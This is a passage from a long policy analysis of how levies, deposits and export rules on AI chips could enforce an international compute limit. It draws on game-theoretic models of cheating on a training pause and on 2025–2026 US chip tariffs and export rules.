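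This date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

When two countries are more alike, the follower catches up sooner. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months and need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the standard monitoring cost, these two countries could not sustain an agreement.

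A levy might delay a rival's catching up by slowing its purchases of chips, but the effect could be modest. Gan calculates that halving the growth of the rival's research capacity would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's advances would lengthen that time to 14.9 months, so protecting research secrets may delay a rival more than restricting hardware would.

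All the dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control. The model also counts a breach as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader, which may overstate what the follower gains by cheating. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause could overtake the leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts, about four months after resuming on schedule. The follower would benefit only if it could use its temporary lead, perhaps militarily, before then.

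The threat to resume development may also be weak. It is credible with the payoffs above, because a country that has caught its rival cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. But Gan also tries the much higher risks from the scenario behind Plan A, in which an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race. The leader's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

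### If racing endangers the racer

A race this dangerous might also deter governments from cheating. Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this idea in *The Manhattan Trap*, in reply to people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. They assume it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption and argue that it makes racing a mistake.

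A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent would give nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack the project building it before it was finished. If its makers lost control of it, no army could stop it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government, even in a country that had raced to build it to protect its democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that breaks the agreement while its rival complies therefore gets 2 instead of 10. A state would still race if it was sure that its rival was racing, but with these figures it should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that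 its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could hold even if verification was far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion differs from Gan's only because of how they compare racing alone with a mutual pause. Gan's formula gives their result if racing alone is dangerous enough. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent when one country advances alone. If a government believed the chance was above 34 percent, and nothing else changed, advancing alone would be worth less to it than the 2.5 it gets from a mutual pause, so it would no longer be tempted to cheat a complying rival.

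So the gain from a breach depends heavily on what governments believe about the danger. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings in September 2026 suggests he puts the risk well below 34 percent. Katzke and Futerman's argument also covers only superintelligence with a decisive military advantage. A government might break a compute limit for something smaller, such as a model somewhat better at finding weaknesses in foreign computer networks, and would run much less risk of provoking a war or losing control.

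A state can also fear its rival more than it fears the technology. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. They accept that such a government would build it if it thought Chinese dominance was at least as bad as losing control.

### How likely does victory have to be?

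In another model, a state that breaks an agreement might win the race but isn't certain to. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes secure processors on AI chips that could prove how the chips had been used, or enforce agreed rules. To model whether states would keep to an agreement based on these processors, Aarne and Petrie set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0.

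If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the first state to break it has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the figure falls to 56 percent. Above a certain risk of catastrophe, no state would break the agreement even if it were sure to win. When winning is worth 1.5, Aarne and Petrie's stated rule puts this threshold at 67 percent, but their inequality puts it at 33 percent, which is more favourable to an agreement.

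They admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since a state would presumably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth half as much as cooperating, the 74 percent would fall to 61 percent.

If the other side notices a breach at once, the cheat has little more than an even chance of winning, but a long delay gives it much better odds. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than agreements whose rules the chips enforce. Under verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond immediately. If the chips enforce the rules and one state finds a way around them, the others remain bound until they can unlock their own chips. But verification alone would leave all the states with large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a collapse of the agreement could lead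 to a very fast race.

A state's incentive to race also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the two are nearly equal, both tend to race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely bad. If one is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other races because that is its only chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited at present, but that growing fear of uncontrolled AI could make one serve both states' interests.

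A laggard does not always take the gamble. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A capable laggard in a hostile rivalry is more worrying, and many American officials see China in roughly those terms.

Inspections can change these calculations by revealing how far apart the states are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but can take more risks when they learn they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. An inspector's report could therefore reassure a government that its rival was complying, but also show that cheating briefly would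 be enough to overtake the rival.

Members could reduce the gain from a breach by rewarding the technological laggard for holding back, instead of penalising it. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it holds only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

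### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Governments may agree that some amount of training compute is dangerous but not know how much. Experiments on climate negotiations suggest that this uncertainty could seriously weaken cooperation.

In these experiments, players can spend their own money to cut emissions. If the group spends too little, it crosses a threshold and everyone suffers a heavy loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that when players know where the threshold is, the fear of crossing it turns the problem into a coordination game, and groups are almost certain to avoid disaster. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference, but not knowing where the threshold lies turns the game back into a prisoners' dilemma.

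In an example with invented figures, ten players would each lose 50 in a disaster, and cutting one unit of emissions costs 1. If preventing the disaster takes exactly 100 units of cuts and the other nine have made 90, the last player can avoid losing 50 by spending 10.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, with every value equally likely. Spending 10 then lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. This is worth 5 to the player who spends it and 50 to the whole group, so the player would lose by spending it even though the group would gain. If the threshold were between 90 and 110, each unit in that range would lower the chance by 5 percentage points. A player who spends 1 on such a unit would get a benefit worth 2.5, so each player has a reason to pay.

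With these figures, cooperation becomes each player's best choice once the range is narrower than 50 units. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, describe a theory with a similar dividing line, under which collective action should succeed when uncertainty is small and fail when it is large.

In the experiments, groups with an uncertain threshold also tended to pledge less than they had proposed, and then contribute less than they had pledged. But according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players who faced an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than players who faced no threshold.

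It is very uncertain how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Dozens of existing models already exceed the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, so the danger does not begin exactly there, and better algorithms keep lowering the point where it might. A government that wanted to train a model with twice the allowed compute could reasonably think that this one run would probably be safe, and several governments could reason the same way, one after another.

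Tests of what models can do might narrow the range, if they could reliably show that a dangerous capability was close. Even then, the experiments probably make a compute limit look easier to maintain than it would be. Players who contributed less kept more money, but they did not gain power over the others, as a state or company that broke a limit might.

### What companies gain

Governments would sign the agreement, but companies train most of the models. A company that broke a compute limit would mainly gain customers and revenue, and others would bear most of the damage if something went wrong.

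In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies would slow down without any government forcing them to. In their model, two companies each choose a speed of development, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

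A company, like a state, gains more from advancing when its rival holds back. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose, with invented figures, that both start with a profit of 100, and that one step of progress raises a company's own profit by 60 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. If the rival holds back, a company that advances goes from 100 to 160, a gain of 60. If the rival advances too, the company makes 128 by advancing and 80 by holding back, so advancing gains it 48.

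Even so, self-interest can slow the companies down. Both race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high, the leading company stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Companies in the model care only about their own lost profits, so it takes a greater risk to slow them down than if they also counted the harm to everybody else.

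Secrecy makes restraint harder for companies, as it does for states in Gan's model. A company's internal models can be well ahead of those it sells. If rivals learn of its progress only after a delay, it can build a larger lead before they respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, each waits for the other to give up first, which economists call a war of attrition.

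Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which is consistent with companies being willing to stop together but not alone. But a company gives up little by expressing support publicly. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could protect the profits of established companies. If the critics are right, newer companies that have yet to reach the frontier may have the most to gain from breaking a limit.

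A government can control companies on its own territory without a levy, by fining them, closing their data centres or prosecuting their managers. The levy matters if the government prefers to let a breach continue. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a race among private companies and a race led by the American government as separate scenarios, but they expect governments to become more involved as AI becomes strategically important. The government responsible for enforcing the limit would then share in the gains from breaking it.

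A company could also move to a country outside the agreement. It could bring its researchers and copy its models, but it would still need to buy chips or rent computing time there. If members taxed chips sold to that country, the company would bear much of the cost, either directly or through higher rental prices. The Montreal Protocol's import bans were meant to stop CFC makers from making such a move, but an AI company could still serve customers in member countries over the internet unless those countries blocked its services.

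A country with no frontier developers has little to gain from breaking a limit by itself, but if developers can relocate, it could attract one by staying outside the agreement. The company would pay the levy, while the host would tax the company and might get early use of its models.

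## What could be taxed, and why tax it instead of refusing to sell it?

A company that left a member country to escape a compute limit would still need chips, and a chip goes through several stages of production and sale before anyone trains a model on it. Members could collect a levy at any of these stages. The levy would be easiest to collect at a stage with few sellers, all in member countries, and a product that officials can count. But it must also add enough to the cost of training to influence a government, and levies at the stages that are easiest to police tend to add little.

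### From lithography machine to rented hour

The table lists the main suppliers outside China. An accelerator is a finished AI chip, with its processor and memory joined in one package.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home countries | What a collector could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Every machine, its buyer and its location |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Processors made for each customer |
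| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few contractors, such as ASE and Amkor | Taiwan, United States | Processors joined to memory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Memory stacks sold to each customer |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, then AMD, Google and others | United States | Chips sold, their price and the first buyer |
| Rented computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | Dozens of countries | Chips rented, hours used and the paying customer |

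ASML ships a few dozen extreme-ultraviolet machines a year, at roughly $200 million each, so members could easily count them. But a levy on the machines would hardly affect the price of a chip. If one machine helps print a million AI chips during its working life, a 50 percent levy on it would add $100 million, or $100 a chip, compared with $20,000 for a 50 percent levy on a $40,000 chip. Refusing to sell the machine has a much larger effect, because the buyer loses all the chips it would have printed.

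Fabrication is also easy to watch. TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its five-nanometre process, and probably only two or three plants can run it, according to notes on a draft treaty published on the website If Anyone Builds It. The same processes produce phone chips, but AI chips are currently easy to tell apart because they have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

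Members would have to revise their definition of a taxable chip as designs changed, because companies would otherwise design chips that fell just outside it. Nvidia similarly built its H20 chip specifically to meet American export limits for China, as Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A percentage levy at the fabrication stage would raise little, since most of an accelerator's price comes from later work and the designer's profit. A fixed sum per processor would avoid that problem.

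Memory and packaging are most useful for checking other companies' figures. An Nvidia H200, for example, carries six stacks of memory. If memory makers sold six million stacks for H200s and Nvidia declared 900,000 chips, the tax collector would know that memory for about 100,000 more chips was unaccounted for.

The accelerator is the obvious thing to tax, because it carries the full price and its designer knows the first buyer. Later buyers are harder to follow. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to it until June 2025 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The deals between the two companies were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, *Commerce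 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Senators have proposed making the Commerce Department track AI chips after their sale, which would also help a tax collector.

Of the things that could be taxed, rented computing is the closest to training but also the hardest to police. Providers know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. They know less about what the customer is computing, or who controls a customer that is a shell company.

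### Four ways to charge

An export levy on sales to non-members is the simplest design. Its main weakness is that it gives the same chip two prices. With a 50 percent levy, someone could buy a chip for $40,000 in a member country, resell it to an outsider for slightly less than the taxed price of $60,000, and make almost $20,000. To prevent this, members would have to watch every buyer on their own territory.

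Alternatively, members could tax every chip as it left the factory and refund the tax to buyers in countries that kept to the agreement. Every buyer would pay $60,000 per chip. A buyer in a member country would get $20,000 back after inspectors confirmed that the chip was running in a registered data centre. Anyone who smuggled the chip out before the inspection would lose the refund.

A buyer who received the whole refund at once could still sell the chip the next day. If members paid it in five yearly instalments of $4,000, the buyer would have a reason to keep the chip where inspectors could find it. A country that withdrew after two instalments would also lose the other three, or $12,000 a chip. An ordinary export levy would not impose this loss on a country that left with chips already installed. However, even an honest company buying 100,000 chips would have to pay $2 billion in tax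 before it got anything back.

Under a deposit scheme, each member government would hand over a sum for every chip on its territory and lose the money if it broke the limit. The other members would have to prove a breach, whereas a refund requires the buyer to prove compliance. A government with 100,000 chips and a deposit of $20,000 on each would stand to lose $2 billion. If it had a 32 percent chance of being caught, which was enough to deter a breach in Gan's model, cheating would cost it $640 million on average. At 5 percent interest, tying up the $2 billion would cost $100 million a year even if nobody cheated.

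Members could carry out this threat more easily than a trade war, because they would already have the money. But they would also have a motive to allege breaches, so an independent body would need to hold the deposits and judge disputes. The United States and China might prefer to hold each other's deposits, much as Plan A would have each country put its data centres within the other's reach.

An hourly tax on rented computing would cover countries and companies that never buy a chip. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the tax is 50 percent. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model puts the training at about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At the same hourly price, that would cost about $5.6 million in rent and $2.8 million in tax, which would hardly deter a government that wanted the model. Members could make the tax rate rise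 steeply with the number of chips a customer uses at once, which would also spare small users. Customers would then try to split large jobs among several providers, so providers would have to share information about who was renting from them.

### Washington's 25 percent

No government has taxed chips to enforce a limit on AI training. The United States has charged for access to chips for other reasons, and its experience shows how such a tax might work.

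The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, including the H20, in return for export licences.

For the more powerful H200, the government instead changed its licensing policy. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export the chip to China and began reviewing applications case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the change in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It limited the change to the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips already on sale in the United States.

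The same month, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X, Supply Chain Dive reported. H200s bound for China went through the United States so that the government could collect the tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), ruled this out. The import tariff therefore worked as a levy on exports, which the US Constitution does not allow Congress to tax directly.

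In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China was also limiting imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries under case-by-case Chinese licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

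Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At a rate of 25 percent, the government could have collected up to $600 million from these sales. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped them, and it left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

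This episode shows that a government can collect a levy from one large supplier. It provides little evidence about how buyers respond to a levy, because licences on both sides determined how many chips they could have. China could not lower the rate by changing its behaviour, so the charge gave it no reason to accept a limit on training.

Inside the United States, the tariff has had much less effect. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and several other uses. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid little of the tariff on about $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026. Like a levy with refunds for members, the tariff depends on what happens to a chip after it arrives, but it grants the relief in advance. The proclamation left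 the Commerce Department to decide whether importers would have to certify how they would use the chips.

The data-centre exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was due to give Trump a review of the market by 1 July but had not published one by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). The planned second phase would tax many more chips and give relief to companies that invest in American production. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). In late October, when the wider tariff was still only a plan, the industry group CCIA estimated in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that applying it to data centres would cost the country about $180 billion a year, twice the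 group's June figure. CCIA represents technology companies that oppose the tariff, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

The planned relief is close to what a compute agreement would need, because a company could avoid the tax by doing what the government wanted. Under an agreement, the condition for relief would be compliance with the compute limit instead of investment in the United States. That condition would also apply to whole countries, whose AI training is much harder to observe than a new factory.

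### A licence for rented computing

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule meant to prevent this. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

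The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that serves certain companies on a large scale. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule builds on an older policy. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had told exporters that they still needed licences to supply chips to companies based in those places.

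The threshold for a large scale is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips could reach their proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. A compute limit as strict as theirs would need a much lower threshold.

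Several details of the rule would be useful for taxing rented computing. It adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so a provider can't escape it by dividing a customer's chips among buildings. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Providers must find out who owns their customers, because a subsidiary in Singapore with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. A tax collector would need much the same information.

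Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." A levy would put similar pressure on a country that left an agreement. The rule also requires new licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. It exempts many sales to US-based companies.

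The rule charges no tax. Approving every applicant that paid would turn the licence into a levy, but the bureau wants to stop these countries' companies from training advanced models on American chips, whatever they are willing to pay.

### Access for members only

Several proposals for international AI agreements would also control access without a tax. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose domestic rules met common standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using uncertified countries' AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Both restrictions could be conditions of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with uncertified ones would risk losing its own certification.

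This penalty would cover much more trade than a chip levy, which brings it closer to Nordhaus's tariff on all imports. But customs officers would have to know whether a product had involved AI from an uncertified country. The members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on a similar ban because they could not tell which electronics had been made with CFCs.

Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement avoids this problem because it controls the chips themselves. It would bar states from importing advanced chips unless an International AI Agency had certified their regulation. Belfield combines the agreement with a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training. Countries outside that alliance would have to accept regulation to get chips, while the most capable models would belong to others. China seems unlikely to accept these terms, although a country with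 no frontier developers might.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes offering countries more in return for joining. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and use their control of AI hardware to stop non-members from undermining these efforts. The shared benefits could encourage countries to join, as the ozone fund did for India and China, so that the agreement would not rely only on what countries lose by staying out.

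The draft by Scher and colleagues has the strictest terms for outsiders, since it would ban chip sales to them. According to the notes on *If Anyone Builds It*, outsiders could still rent computing in member countries under supervision. Members could also withdraw that access and even stop outsiders from using their AI models. The notes suggest that members could stop making AI chips altogether if smuggling proved impossible to prevent.

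In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed most of it in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

The U.S. government has since made separate deals with individual governments. Later in November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reported an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. Deals like this could weaken a future compute agreement, because a country that can get chips by bargaining with Washington has less need to join a treaty to get them.

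### Why charge instead of refusing?

A tax costs the seller less than a ban, and some of what the seller loses goes to member governments as revenue. The table illustrates this with invented figures. Without the tax, a non-member would buy 10,000 chips at $40,000 each. Each chip costs $10,000 to make, and the buyer orders 1,000 fewer for every ten percentage points of tax. The seller does not change its pre-tax price.

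| Levy | Chips sold | Seller's profit | Tax revenue | Profit and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $300 million | – | $300 million |
| 25% | 7,500 | $225 million | $75 million | $300 million |
| 50% | 5,000 | $150 million | $100 million | $250 million |
| 75% | 2,500 | $75 million | $75 million | $150 million |
| Ban | 0 | – | – | – |

In this example, a 25 percent levy costs the members nothing overall, because the revenue makes up for the lost profit. A 50 percent levy halves the outsider's purchases and costs the members $50 million, whereas a ban costs them $300 million. Eichner and Pethig found that members often had no interest in carrying out trade bans, and the levy's lower cost helps with this problem. A seller with few rivals can also gain from a moderate export tax, as in the climate models.

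The seller would lose much less from the ban if it could find other customers. If chips were scarce and companies in member countries would buy all 10,000 at the same price, the seller would lose nothing. Members could then refuse to sell to outsiders without upsetting their own chip companies.

Members could also spend the revenue on inspections, or on computing for poorer countries that joined. But they might set the rate too low in order to protect that revenue. In the table, revenue is highest at 50 percent, when the outsider still gets 5,000 chips. Raising the levy to 75 percent would halve the number of chips but reduce revenue by $25 million. A finance ministry that had come to rely on the money might resist the increase.

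Members can also adjust a levy gradually. They might start at 10 percent and raise it as more countries joined, which would reduce the risk of a trade war while the group was small. A ban can be gradual too, if members license a limited number of sales and lower that number each year. But terms that are easy to adjust may give other governments less reason to change their policies. Washington changed its terms for chip sales to China several times between April 2025 and November 2026, and a government that expects the terms to change again next year has little reason to alter its AI policy to suit this year's. Members could avoid this problem by fixing the schedule of rates in a treaty in advance.

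A levy leaves members unsure how many chips an outsider will buy. In the table, a 75 percent levy reduces orders to 2,500, but a government that wanted the chips for its armed forces might pay the tax and buy 9,000. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that fixing the quantity is better than fixing the price when a small excess could do great harm. Exceeding a compute limit could do such harm if the limit's advocates are right about the danger. Members could still raise money by capping the number of chips sold to outsiders and auctioning licences to buy them.

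A ban gives an outsider a stronger reason to develop its own chips than a tax does. A 50 percent levy would let a local manufacturer charge up to $60,000 for a chip as good as a $40,000 import, but it would still have to compete with the import, whereas a ban would give it the whole market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The difference between a tax and a ban may be small in China, where the government was already restricting imports of the H200 and favouring domestic chips.

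The most serious objection to a levy is that it sells permission to do something dangerous. A carbon tax also lets polluters pay to pollute, but each tonne of carbon does limited damage, and the tax can be set to match it. No payment would make up for an AI system that nobody could control. Charging for a forbidden act can also make it seem acceptable. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those centres nearly doubled, and stayed high after the fines ended. Governments may not respond as parents do, but one that had paid a large levy might reasonably feel entitled to use its chips as it liked.

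This matters more when the limit is strict. The 10,000 H100s ordered in the table could reach Scher and colleagues' ceiling in about 28 hours. Even a 75 percent levy would leave the outsider with enough chips to reach it in less than five days. Selling at any price would defeat the purpose of such a low ceiling, unless the levy persuaded the outsider to join before it had bought many chips. Plan A's limits are looser, so a few thousand unmonitored chips would matter much less.

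Members could combine the two methods by taxing small orders, which most countries would want for hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses, and refusing any sale that took a country's total above a fixed amount. To apply either rule, they would need to know how many chips each outsider already had.

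## How large would the levy have to be?

A levy deters a country only if it costs the country more than it expects to gain by breaking the compute limit. Nobody has measured that gain, but the payoffs in Gan's model can serve as an example. A country gets 2.5 if both sides pause, 3.2 if it advances while its rival pauses, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances. These payoffs are illustrative, so the penalties calculated from them are too.

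### The penalty in the model

If the rival keeps pausing after a breach, the cheat gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, so a penalty it is certain to pay must be at least 0.7 to cancel the gain. Full strategic control is worth 4 in the model, so the penalty must be at least 17.5 percent of that value.

The penalty has to be larger if discovery is uncertain. It must be 1.4 if the chance of discovery is 50 percent, and about 2.2 if it is 32 percent. A cheat also loses 2.2 when its rival catches it and resumes racing, because its payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0. A levy of that size could replace the threat to resume racing.

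A smaller levy could add to that threat. If a cheat pays a penalty of L on top of facing a renewed race, the chance of discovery needed to deter it is

0.7 / (2.2 + L).

| Penalty if discovered | Share of the value of control | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 17.5% | 24% |
| 1.3 | 32.5% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 62.5% | 15% |
| 4.8 | 120% | 10% |

In Gan's formulas, a penalty of 1.3 cuts the monitoring that the two countries need by about 42 percent. The agreement in the main example could then last until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, instead of month 18.9. After that, the pause would end before a cheating country could catch up.

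However, the other members must still be willing to collect the levy after the rival has gone back to racing. By then the limit has collapsed, and they would be taxing one country for breaking an agreement that nobody is keeping. They might prefer to drop the tax in return for a new deal. The deposits described earlier would avoid this problem.

### Chips and training in 2026

Gan's payoffs are not in dollars, so we need chip prices to estimate how much money a levy could collect. According to Tom's Hardware, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia plans to charge large cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin, its newest accelerator. The 72 accelerators in a previous-generation rack cost about $2.5 million, or roughly $35,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. The $40,000 price used in the earlier examples is between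 these two.

At that price, 100,000 accelerators cost $4 billion, and a 25 percent levy on them comes to $1 billion. Members could collect more by taxing whole racks, which also contain processors, memory and networking equipment. A Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million, so a 25 percent levy on enough racks for 100,000 chips would come to $2.7 billion, about twice as much as the same levy on the Rubin chips alone.

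A billion dollars is a lot compared with the cost of one training run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. But a developer can use its chips for many runs, and most of its research computing goes to work other than final training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of this paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

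Spending has grown quickly since then. In *The finances of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720 to $740 billion this year, or about $2 billion a day, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

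A levy would also raise the cost of a data centre by less than its headline rate. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, and that servers account for 60 percent of that. A 25 percent levy on the servers would therefore add 15 percent, or about $1.3 billion a year. At its recent rate of growth, OpenAI's spending on computing rises by 15 percent in less than seven weeks. In an older Epoch AI analysis that also counted researchers' pay, hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, so the same levy would have raised the total by 12 to 17 percent.

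### What rate would be enough?

The table shows the levy rate required for several assumed values of strategic control, since there is no evidence of the actual value. It uses the certain penalty of 17.5 percent, the easiest case for a levy because members discover every breach. It also assumes that the country buys the same number of chips whatever the rate.

| Assumed value of control | Penalty needed | Rate on 100,000 chips | Rate on a million chips |
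|---|---|---|---|
| $5.7 billion | $1 billion | 25% | 2.5% |
| $100 billion | $17.5 billion | 438% | 44% |
| $1 trillion | $175 billion | 4,375% | 438% |

A 25 percent levy on 100,000 chips would deter only a government that valued control at less than $5.7 billion. A major power would probably value it at far more. Even $1 trillion is only about 3 percent of America's annual output. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon's management as believing its cloud business alone could reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

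No single country buys enough chips for a moderate levy to raise $175 billion. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. At that pace, a 25 percent levy on all its data-centre sales worldwide would raise about $108 billion a year.

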